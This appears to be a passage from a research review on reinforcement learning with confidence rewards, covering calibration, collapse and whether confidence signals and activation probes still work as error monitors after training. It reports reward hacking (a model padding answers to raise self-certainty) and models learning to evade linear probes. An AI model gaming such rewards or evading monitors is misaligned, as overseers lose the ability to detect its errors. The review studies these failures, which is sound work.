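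| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0 → 97.0 | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 | – |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 → 61.1 | 25.1 | 19.6 | – | – |

With PPO, training on the model's own confidence lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in four of six tests and barely raised it in the other two. DPO raised ECE in four of five tests, and the human-preference reward raised it in all four. Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own confidence, which they call RLSF, improves calibration.

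On ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions, training improved calibration by making the model more confident. The model was right 97% of the time and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 3 of the original 16.1 points of ECE. The rest was underconfidence, which training reduced by raising mean confidence from at most 87% to at least 92%.

On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 6.7 points and ECE fell by 5.5. If the error was all overconfidence, mean confidence rose slightly, from about 80% to 81%. Under the same assumption, Qwen's mean confidence on GSM8K rose from about 96.5% to nearly 100%. MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, is the only dataset where the fall in ECE suggests that confidence went down.

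RLSF is also a mild test of confidence rewards because its reward model is fixed and scores the text of a response. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward just by concentrating its probabilities, as it can with Intuitor or RENT. Comparable before-and-after ECE figures for self-certainty, entropy and majority rewards are hard to find. Yang and colleagues warn that minimising entropy may eventually produce overconfidence, so they recommend checking calibration separately.

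### When every sample agrees

Majority rewards act directly on agreement, so their effect on its calibration is easier to predict. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model gives its most common answer to each question 70% of the time, and that answer is right on 70 questions. If agreement is used as the confidence in the majority answer, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21.

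Sharpening to the limit raises agreement to 100% on every question, but the majority answer is still right on only 70. ECE and the Brier score are both 0.30. The accuracy of a single response has risen from 58% to 70%, so someone who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement. Training on correct answers could also raise agreement to 100%, but on the training questions it would do so by making the right answer more common.

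Real runs can do worse than this example because majority answers also change. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual MATH-500 problems through TTRL. By the end of training, 53.8% of problems counted as degraded and 0.2% as learned for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 13.8% and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B. These counts are relevant to unanimous wrong answers, but they don't measure calibration.

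### Training on correct answers

Before confidence rewards became popular, researchers already knew that reinforcement learning could make models overconfident. Studies from 2022 and 2023 had found that training on human preferences often made chat models less calibrated. RLVR removes the human rater, but its reward depends only on whether the answer is right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) observes that nothing in that objective lowers the model's confidence when it is wrong.

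Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to reward correct answers and tested it on AIME 2024. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define confidence as the product of the token probabilities. That product could hardly average 0.88 over a long solution, so they probably scored only the final answer or adjusted for length. In either case, the higher confidence reflects more concentrated token probabilities.

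*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) also found that GRPO with correct answers raised confidence in wrong responses. Its proposed explanation is that GRPO gives every token in a successful response the same advantage, including tokens that only affect style. Many of those tokens also appear in wrong responses, so the model becomes more certain of them there too.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed study of entropy and overconfidence under RLVR in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared the average log-probability per token in right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap.

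Jin, Gao and colleagues then varied how strongly training favoured entropy by adding α times the entropy to the objective. Overconfidence was greatest with α = −0.001, followed by no entropy term, α = 0.001 and α = 0.002. Entropy collapse followed a similar order. They call the narrowing gap miscalibration, but it measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They did not compute ECE for these runs.

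### Supervised fine-tuning and the choice of algorithm

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, and tested it on seven sets of questions. For classification, confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

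Xie and colleagues report that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, while fine-tuning cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. They argue that fine-tuning teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, whereas reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of whatever earns more reward, even if the advantage is small. Their starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning can repair calibration than that GRPO damages it.

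*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports the same contrast. GRPO improved accuracy more, while fine-tuning gave much better calibration, including on unfamiliar data. The base model almost never produced a response with moderate confidence in its decision, so GRPO had almost no well-calibrated responses to reinforce.

Fine-tuning improves calibration when the labels reflect how often answers are right, but a model's own answers don't reflect this. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on its own unchecked answers for five rounds. Before training, they rescaled its logits so that confidence in its multiple-choice answers roughly matched its accuracy. After five rounds, with the same rescaling, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 points, although accuracy had hardly changed. Accuracy on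 the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Whether training makes a model overconfident also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while PPO and RLOO kept them calibrated. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards fixed the overconfidence.

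An example shows how that division can do harm. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, half the responses in a group predict 0.7 and half predict 0.9, and the reward is minus the squared error.

| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, undivided | Advantage of 0.9, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
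| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the overconfident prediction loses on average. With it, a large loss counts no more than a small win, so training reinforces the prediction that wins more often. The example shows that some overconfidence comes from the algorithm, whatever the source of the reward, though it doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, where the correct answer is fixed. RLSF got its good results with PPO, so the choice of algorithm may have contributed to them.

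Reinforcement learning also doesn't make every use of confidence worse. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du et al., 2026) compared models trained from the same base and found that confidence after RLVR was the least useful before reasoning began but the most useful for filtering finished answers.

### Confidence in words

Stated confidence can stay the same while accuracy changes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with GRPO, using a reward that combined correctness with a Brier term for the model's written confidence. Over 437 updates, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. ECE was lowest, at 0.121, when accuracy was highest and rose to 0.222 when accuracy was lowest. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so better settings might have changed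 the result.

There seems to be no comparable measurement for models trained on self-certainty, entropy or majority agreement. It is unclear whether such a model would also write more confident statements, because its reward doesn't depend on how accurately it states its confidence.

### From a hedged answer to a confident mistake

An experiment on questions about images suggests how pressure towards certainty can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even when the model's weights don't change. In *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B four extra vectors to use as unwritten reasoning before it answered. For each question, they first adjusted the vectors to match the relevant parts of the image. They then tried small random changes to the vectors, and gave a higher reward the more the next-token distribution concentrated from one vector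 to the next.

The confidence stage raised accuracy by 1.3 points on MMMU, a set of 847 college-level multiple-choice questions, which is a net gain of about 11 correct answers. Zhang, Tao and colleagues read the responses to questions that the model had answered correctly before the confidence stage but got wrong after it. Most were calculations whose exact result was not among the options. Before the confidence stage, the model hedged and picked the closest option, which was often right, but afterwards it committed to a wrong one.

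This is closest to overstated confidence in words, because the evidence comes from reading the responses. Zhang, Tao and colleagues don't say how many cases they found and did not measure calibration. They compared versions with and without the confidence reward, so the reward probably caused these changes. However, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that written reasoning can also make such models overconfident, as when they reach a firm conclusion from an unclear image. On a separate benchmark, accuracy peaked after 15 steps of the confidence stage and then declined.

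### How much of the harm is specific to confidence rewards?

The difference between the two kinds of reward is clearest in the expected update for a single question. With samples drawn from the model's own distribution p and the same reward for every response, the expected update is zero:

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ_y ∇p(y) = 0

Sumit and colleagues use this identity to show that training a model on its own samples need not sharpen it. In their experiments, most of the sharpening came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a sampling rule that dropped unlikely tokens. When they removed both, entropy stayed flat over the rounds, but they ran this test only once.

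If the reward is the log-probability of the response, the expected update becomes

E[log p(y) · ∇ log p(y)] = ∇ Σ_y p(y) log p(y) = −∇H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy over whole responses. The model is then directly minimising its entropy, and the correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. Length normalisation and GRPO's scaling change the exact expression, and self-certainty has a different formula, but these rewards also favour certainty for its own sake.

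A correctness reward increases only the total probability of right responses. An even split between two right responses earns as much as putting all the probability on one of them, so RLVR allows sharpening without requiring it. This contradicts Ma, Wen and colleagues' argument that the optimum must put all the probability on a single right response. In one of Jin, Gao and colleagues' runs, an adjustable entropy bonus kept entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose higher than without the bonus. Their run with α = −0.001 instead added a small reward for certainty to the correctness reward, and overconfidence got worse.

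*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the best direct comparison. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on programming problems with GRPO, using either real tests or one of four certainty measures as the reward. They measured token probabilities but did not report ECE. Trajectory entropy in the table has its sign reversed, so lower values mean more certainty.

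| | Trajectory entropy | Self-certainty | Response length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1.05 | 23.8 | about 7,300 |
| Real tests, 100 updates | 0.92 | 24.5 | about 5,300 |
| Certainty rewards, 100 updates | 0.10–0.21 | 30.6–36.2 | 731–1,049 |

Trajectory entropy fell by 12% with real tests and by 80–90% with certainty rewards. The extra certainty did not come with better programs. The model trained with real tests solved 15.4% of LiveCodeBench problems after 100 updates, while the one trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by update 200. Self-certainty training raised certainty for both right and wrong programs. Some of the rise in certainty may reflect different text rather than a more confident model, since the responses had become much shorter. Scoring the same responses with both models would separate the two effects.

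The damage was also harder to undo after longer training on self-certainty. Jin, Zhao and colleagues took models trained this way and gave them 40 more updates with real tests. Accuracy reached 15.1% when they started from update 50, about the same as training with real tests from scratch, but only 12.0% when they started from update 105. A model trained on token-level entropy instead reached 14.8% from update 105.

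Sumit and colleagues ran a smaller test of selection by confidence. When they fine-tuned the model on the more confident half of its answers in each round, its confidence ended 4.6 points above its accuracy. When they used a random half and the same number of updates, confidence ended 0.3 points below accuracy. They ran the confident-half experiment only once, but its result is in the same direction as that of the programming comparison.

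Reinforcement learning in general therefore raises confidence in wrong answers somewhat, and GRPO can add to this under any reward. Confidence rewards train directly for certainty, and in Jin, Zhao and colleagues' comparison they caused most of the fall in entropy. Their share may differ in other models, because RLVR alone sharpened other models much more. The comparison also doesn't measure how much of the calibration error confidence rewards caused, which would require ECE or Brier scores from matched runs with both kinds of reward.

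## Can a signal that has been optimised still serve as a monitor?

While a model is in use, a monitor flags answers that may be wrong so that a person or another system can check them. Ranking matters more than calibration here. A reviewer who can check only the least certain tenth of answers can still find errors when all the scores are far too high, as long as wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. Training on a confidence signal raises it for right and wrong answers alike, so the monitor stays useful only if a gap remains between the two.

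### Two questions after sharpening

Suppose a model gives its most common answer to question A 60% of the time and to question B 90% of the time, and these percentages are also the chances that the answers are right. Training with the majority reward makes the model give both answers more often. Two idealised sharpening steps with β = 0.5 multiply the odds of the model giving each answer by 54.6.

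| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share before | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Majority share after two steps | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Chance that 16 samples all agree, before | 0.03% | 18.5% |
| Chance that 16 samples all agree, after | 82% | 97% |

The answers are no more likely to be right than before, so the shares now overstate that likelihood by 39 percentage points for A and 10 for B. The shares are no longer calibrated, but B still ranks above A. Anyone who knew the exact shares could recover the original values by dividing the odds by 54.6.

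In practice, a monitor has to estimate the shares by counting samples. With 16 samples per question, B shows more agreement than A in 98% of trials before sharpening, counting ties as half. After sharpening, the figure falls to 57%, because in most trials all 16 samples agree on both questions. The difference still exists, but a monitor would need about 400 samples to get five dissenting answers to question A on average.

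The order also depends on both questions going through the same number of training steps. If A was in the training set and B was not, A could end at 0.988 while B stayed near 0.9. The monitor would then give the higher score to the answer that is more likely to be wrong.

Self-certainty and token-level entropy avoid the counting problem because they give every response a continuous score. But if training shrinks the part of the score that reflects correctness, differences in length, wording and the share of digits can hide what remains of it.

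### Intuitor's separation test

Zhao and colleagues tested whether self-certainty could still tell right answers from wrong ones after they had used it as a training reward. They compared models trained with Intuitor and models trained with GRPO using a reward for correct answers. They applied a Mann–Whitney U test to each model's MATH500 responses, which uses the same pairwise comparisons as AUROC.

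The Intuitor model had the lowest p-value and the largest effect size. Self-certainty therefore separated right from wrong responses better after training on self-certainty than after training on correct answers, even though Intuitor had raised self-certainty scores overall. Zhao and colleagues see no sign of reward hacking in this. They also take the higher average self-certainty of both trained models as evidence of better self-assessment, but the average does not measure how well a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

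The evaluations used greedy decoding, so the test probably included only one response per problem. A score can do well on such a test by separating easy problems from hard ones. A monitor in use faces the same task, because it usually sees one answer to each of many questions. But the result is weaker evidence for self-certainty as a reward in GRPO, which compares several responses to the same problem.

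Zhao and colleagues don't say which checkpoint they tested, and their full runs with this size of model lasted only 58 updates. So the result describes a model that was still working well, and doesn't show whether the separation would last through a longer run.

Confidence can stop working as a monitor if a run collapses later in training. In the Intuitor run by Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose while its accuracy fell to zero. AUROC is undefined when no answers are right, but a fixed threshold would clearly have failed. An alarm that flagged responses below the model's earlier average self-certainty would probably have flagged fewer at the end, when all were wrong. Collapse under the majority reward can be just as hard to detect. If a model gives the same answer to every question, agreement is 100% on all of them and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. As a model collapses,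 the signal's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones could fade slowly or disappear at once, and only measurements at successive checkpoints can show which.

### Confident errors in ordinary chat models

Confidence signals can lose their value as monitors even when they are not part of the reward. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. None of these models was trained on a confidence reward. The study measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and called an error confident if that mean was at least 0.95.

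The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base models. They also gave more right answers with high confidence, so the share of confident answers that were right is a more useful measure for a monitor.

| Model | Confident answers, base | Share right | Confident answers, tuned | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 96% | 5,499 | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 97% | 6,908 | 74% |
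| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 97% | 5,592 | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 97% | 5,326 | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 96% | 8,788 | 77% |

A rule that accepts every answer with confidence above 0.95 lets through about one error in 30 with a base model, but one in four with the tuned version of Mistral-7B or Qwen3-8B.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, because the tuned models still made more confident errors than their base models when the prompt had no chat formatting. But the prompt also matters a great deal, since removing the formatting eliminated 47%, 59% and 83% of confident errors in the three tuned models they tested this way.

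They also followed the public checkpoints of the Tulu 3 model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The base model made 63 confident errors, which rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO (training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses) and 852 after RLVR. Over the same stages, the share of confident answers that were right fell from 96% to 87%. This fits the earlier finding that training on correct answers can also raise confidence in wrong ones.

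### Which signals still detect those errors?

Huang and colleagues then tested several signals on answers that had already passed the 0.95 threshold, using 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of two tuned models. The table gives each signal's AUROC.

| Signal | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across 10 samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
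| Entropy at the final layer | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Agreement between samples performed close to chance because the models repeated their mistakes. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, Mistral-7B gave the same wrong answer again in 68% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 72%. Entropy at the final layer, which measures the spread of the next-token distribution, kept some information. Even when one token has more than 95% of the probability, the remainder can be concentrated on a few other tokens or spread over many.

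The agreement figures should be treated with caution. In a related analysis of the models' layers, Huang and colleagues included only confident errors that recurred in at least five samples. If they used the same errors here, that selection alone would have made agreement nearly useless. They also report that agreement had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.981 for Mistral-7B, which would make it an almost perfect detector and contradicts an AUROC of 0.535. However, their test of semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, supports the same conclusion. Its AUROC was 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones.

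A monitor with an AUROC of about 0.7 has limited value. When Huang and colleagues discarded the 20% of confident answers with the highest final-layer entropy, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. A perfect monitor that discarded the same number of answers would have raised accuracy to 93% and 92%.

More preference training weakened the signals further. The next table gives AUROC for a version of Mistral-7B before and after DPO, with a variant of DPO in the last column. Standard DPO always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected response, while the variant does so only up to a limit, which is lower when the original model is uncertain.

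| Signal | Before DPO | Standard DPO | DPO with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.535 | 0.508 | 0.658 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.612 | 0.564 | 0.714 |
| Entropy at the final layer | 0.686 | 0.615 | 0.781 |

The capped version kept all three signals above their starting values, so preference training doesn't have to damage them. The comparison is inexact, though, because training also changes which answers pass the 0.95 threshold.

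Huang and colleagues trained new linear probes on the activations at layer 31 of Mistral-7B to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.809 before DPO and 0.804 after ten passes through the preference data. They report using 2,000 confident errors, but the starting checkpoint made only 1,615 on the full set of questions, so it is unclear which answers they tested. If the result holds, training changed the output probabilities much more than it changed the information a linear probe can extract from the activations.

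### A reward from a frozen model's activations

If probes keep their value when other signals fail, they might also serve as rewards. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT as follows:

1. The model writes a long factual answer. One probe locates the individual claims, and another estimates how likely each one is to be false.
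2. For each claim flagged as probably false, the model makes 32 separate attempts to deal with it. In each attempt it can stand by the claim, correct it or withdraw it.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads each attempt. Two further probes use the copy's activations to estimate the probability that the attempt is a good correction or withdrawal, and this probability becomes the basis of the reward.
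4. Reinforcement learning updates the model. The copy and all four probes stay fixed.

The reward probes never read the model's own activations, so the model can raise its reward only by changing its text. The main attraction of using probes is their low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 updates, and estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

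The reward still depends on labels, because the probes were trained on Gemini's judgments. Gemini had already extracted and checked about five million claims, and graded more than 600,000 attempts to correct or withdraw false ones.

Freezing the scorer does not guarantee safety either. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to compute self-certainty, the model learned to add easy solved problems to its answers. Prasad and colleagues made such padding harder by penalising attempts that were too long, capping the probe's score at 0.95, and giving no positive reward to attempts that the frozen model judged unreadable or too vague. Their probes had also learned from examples of good and bad corrections, whereas self-certainty has no such connection to correctness.

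### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. To get this figure, Prasad and colleagues reused the reward probes when running the trained model, to help choose among 32 attempts at each correction. The next table shows how the number of false claims changes in an average answer of about 60 claims.

| | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall, in points |
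|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the claims it resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points come from the model making fewer false claims without help. The largest part, 35 points, comes from inserting corrections into the answer, which seems to make the model more careful in the text that follows. The last step resolves 3.1 false claims per answer but also spoils 0.9 correct ones that the probes had wrongly flagged.

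Much of this does not depend on the reinforcement learning, since the original model made 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

### Did the probes still work afterwards?

Prasad and colleagues ran the two monitoring probes on the trained model's own activations. The probes were a held-out signal because training had not rewarded the model for raising or lowering their scores. Without inserted corrections, they caught 61% of the false claims, compared with 62% in the original model, and false alarms rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. With inserted corrections, they caught 56%, compared with 62% in the original model in the same setting.

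The two reward probes were a harder test because training had optimised their scores. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 attempts by the trained model, reading activations from either the frozen copy or the trained model itself. With the frozen copy's activations, the chosen attempts corrected 22.7% of the detected false claims and properly withdrew 32.7%. With the trained model's activations, the figures were 22.9% and 32.4%. Training had therefore not made the model's activations unreadable to these probes. But it had not rewarded making them unreadable either, since the reward came from the frozen copy.

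Using the probes to choose among 32 attempts helped less after training. It raised the share of detected false claims that the model resolved from 17% to 31% before training, and from 52% to 55% after. Part of each gain comes from a vote on whether to correct or withdraw the claim. The gain may have shrunk because the trained model's attempts had become more alike, or because the probes were worse at ranking them.

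Training removed another useful signal, the model's choice of whether to stand by a flagged claim, which had served as a second opinion on the probes' alarm. When asked about correct claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, the original model stood by them 37% of the time. The trained model never did, because training rewarded successful corrections and withdrawals but gave nothing for standing by a claim.

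Other checks found little harm. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, and in a blind comparison Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results. If it misses the same errors as the probes, neither test would reveal them. Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand. They acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

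### Training against a toxicity probe

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B. It measures detection with three groups of probes: one that supplied the training signal, one held out of training, and one trained from scratch on the fine-tuned model. The table gives the AUROC for detecting toxic responses.

| Training | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
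|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs ranked by a text classifier | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by one probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe penalty | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, with a probe penalty | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

Within DPO, ranking the pairs by probe scores preserved detection better than ranking them by a text-only classifier, but reduced toxicity slightly less. The DPO run with one probe had lower AUROCs on held-out and retrained probes than any of the supervised runs, so DPO did not preserve detection better than supervised training in general. However, the supervised runs left the models more toxic than they were at the start, which may have kept toxic responses easy to detect.

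Wehner and Fritz suggest that how the probe is used in training matters. In DPO, the probe only decides which response is preferred. In supervised training with a penalty, the gradient passes through the probe, so the update can change the activations the probe reads. The probes used for the penalty lost some accuracy, and retraining recovered it. After DPO with the classifier, retraining did not help.

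These results come from one small model with one run per setting, and Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy. They also cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning. Probes that use attention or take the maximum over tokens were harder to evade. The probes in *Features as Rewards* use attention, which may have made them harder to evade too.

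### Should one signal stay out of training?

The usual argument for a held-out signal is that training does not directly reward the model for deceiving it. If the model raises its reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward signal, a monitor without that flaw can still detect the exploit. The monitoring probes in *Features as Rewards* support this, since they caught almost the same share of false claims after training as before.

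But optimising a reward can also change signals that are not part of it. Self-certainty and token-level entropy are computed from the same next-token distributions, so entropy is a poor check on a model trained for self-certainty. In the programming experiments by Jin, Zhao and colleagues, training on self-certainty also sharply reduced trajectory entropy. In *The Alignment Paradox*, the confidence signals became worse at detecting errors even though none of them was part of the reward.

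A held-out signal can overstate improvement when it shares errors with the reward. Suppose the reward signal is R = c + s + e and the held-out signal is H = c + s + f, where c reflects correctness, s is an error that both signals share, such as a preference for predictable wording, and e and f are errors specific to each. If the parts are independent and normally distributed, selecting for high R raises c, s and e in proportion to their variances. With variances of 1, 2 and 1, a rise of 4 points in R consists of 1 point of correctness, 2 of shared error and 1 of error specific to R. H rises by 3 points because it includes both correctness and the shared error, so three-quarters of the gain in R appears real, although only a quarter comes from correctness.

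The best signal to hold out is therefore one whose errors have different causes from those of the optimised signal. A probe trained on labelled answers is a better candidate than another measure of token probability, and researchers can retrain it as the model changes. This requires some of the labelling that confidence rewards are supposed to avoid, but the amount can be small. Wehner and Fritz trained each of their probes on 500 labelled responses. However, retraining can't recover information that is no longer in the activations.

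Researchers also have to avoid using the signal for other decisions, such as choosing between checkpoints or settings, because they would start to select for its errors too. This pressure is much weaker than that from thousands of weight updates, but it grows with every comparison.

Holding a signal out also has a drawback, because the signal might have improved the reward. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, using ten probes together preserved detection better than using one, so adding signals to the reward may sometimes protect detection more than holding them out. Wehner and Fritz still needed held-out probes to measure the difference.

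On this evidence, it is worth keeping one signal out of the reward to use as a monitor. If the held-out signal falls while the reward rises, something has probably gone wrong. A rise in both is less informative, because the model may have improved or may have found an error that the two signals share.

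## What keeps the signal tied to correctness?

A held-out signal can reveal that a confidence reward has stopped tracking correctness, but it can't prevent this. To prevent it, researchers have limited training, compared responses more strictly, added evidence from outside the model, or rewarded the model for judging its own accuracy well. Most of these remedies require correct answers or a second model, which confidence rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

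### Small test sets and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to train on few questions. Training stayed stable on small sets of problems but collapsed on larger ones, so He and colleagues recommend confidence rewards for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer.

Rewarding the majority answer has been called safe because accuracy doesn't collapse, but it still makes agreement among the model's answers less useful as a warning of errors. Anyone who needs that warning should record the agreement on each question before training starts.

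With a larger training set, researchers can stop before accuracy falls. Lu and colleagues trained models on MATH with Intuitor and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, that checkpoint averaged 43.5% on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 39.2% before training and 43.8% for GRPO with correct answers. Early stopping helped less with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 0.2 points with Intuitor and 2.9 with correct answers.

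Choosing a checkpoint this way requires labelled problems, though not many. With 200 problems and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to find the exact peak.

The reward can't show when to stop training. *PRISM* trained Qwen2.5-3B for 300 updates, about six passes through MATH, with each of three confidence rewards. The correlation between reward and accuracy during training was close to zero on average, and self-certainty stayed high while accuracy fell. Response length was more informative, because responses began to lengthen at about the time accuracy began to drop. But a rule based on rising length would have missed the decline in Jin, Zhao and colleagues' programming runs, where responses became much shorter.

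### Using collapse to choose a model

He et al. also use collapse to estimate how well a model will respond to reinforcement learning with correct answers. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under the majority reward. A model that collapses later probably started with more correct majority answers, so it may also learn more when trained with correct answers.

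They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they measured how much one training pass through DAPO-17k with correct answers improved its accuracy on AIME 2024. Models that collapsed later generally improved more. The step at which a model collapsed predicted its improvement better than a common alternative, which compares the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts with the chance in a single attempt.

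The test is fastest when the model updates its weights after every problem, because this speeds up collapse. With that setting, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. None collapsed between 22 and 112 steps, so the measure may mainly separate weak candidates from strong ones. Seven models are too few to show how well it ranks similar candidates.

He et al. calculate that full training with correct answers used 5.6 times as many tokens as the test, assuming 32 problems per step. Their tuning runs used 64, which would reduce the ratio to 2.8.

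They define collapse by reward accuracy, which can't be calculated without the correct answers, although they also describe the test as needing none. A version that doesn't use correct answers would have to detect collapse another way, such as by checking whether the model gives the same answer to different questions.

### SIF: winning at several levels of certainty

Lu and colleagues designed Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) to make self-certainty harder to exploit. A few very certain tokens can raise a response's average, so SIF compares responses at several levels of certainty. For each group of responses to one question, it works as follows:

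1. It sorts each response's token-level self-certainty values from highest to lowest and averages them in ten windows spread evenly across this ranking. Responses shorter than 550 tokens take no part.
2. It compares every pair of responses window by window. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. A response that beats at least three-quarters of the others gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
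4. GRPO updates the weights using the responses that took part. If they all have the same reward, SIF skips the question.

Suppose response A leads response B by 10 in the three most certain windows and trails by 1 in the other seven. A's average over the ten windows is 2.3 higher, so a reward based on the average would favour A. Under SIF neither response beats the other, because A leads in only three windows and B in only seven.

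The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the 12 benchmarks after training on MATH. SIF's results come from the last checkpoint, while the other methods had the advantage of their best validation checkpoint.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| TTRL (majority answer) | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
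| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

Without labelled problems to choose a checkpoint, SIF beat Intuitor on all three models, but TTRL did better than SIF on Llama. On the Qwen models, SIF also beat GRPO with correct answers, which is surprising because SIF has less information about which answers are right. This may be due to the settings of the GRPO runs, or to useful habits that Qwen models pick up under many kinds of reward. However, SIF lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.1% to 83.6%.

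Lu and colleagues retrained Qwen3-1.7B without parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On five sets of test questions, the full method scored 47.2%, compared with 46.8% without the comparison across windows, 45.4% without the comparison across peers, and 42.7% for Intuitor. The comparison across windows, which uses several levels of certainty, was the original idea behind SIF, but it added only 0.4 points.

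Filtering alone did not explain SIF's gains. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of filters, Intuitor's final accuracy was 62.7% without a filter, 65.2% when it ignored responses under 550 tokens, and 61.8% when it discarded random responses at the same rate as SIF. SIF's final accuracy was 72.7%.

SIF slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The accuracy of the responses sampled during training fell from 75.2% midway to 71.1% at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. The responses that SIF's filter kept were 4.7 points more accurate than the full batch early in training, but only 2.2 points more accurate at the end.

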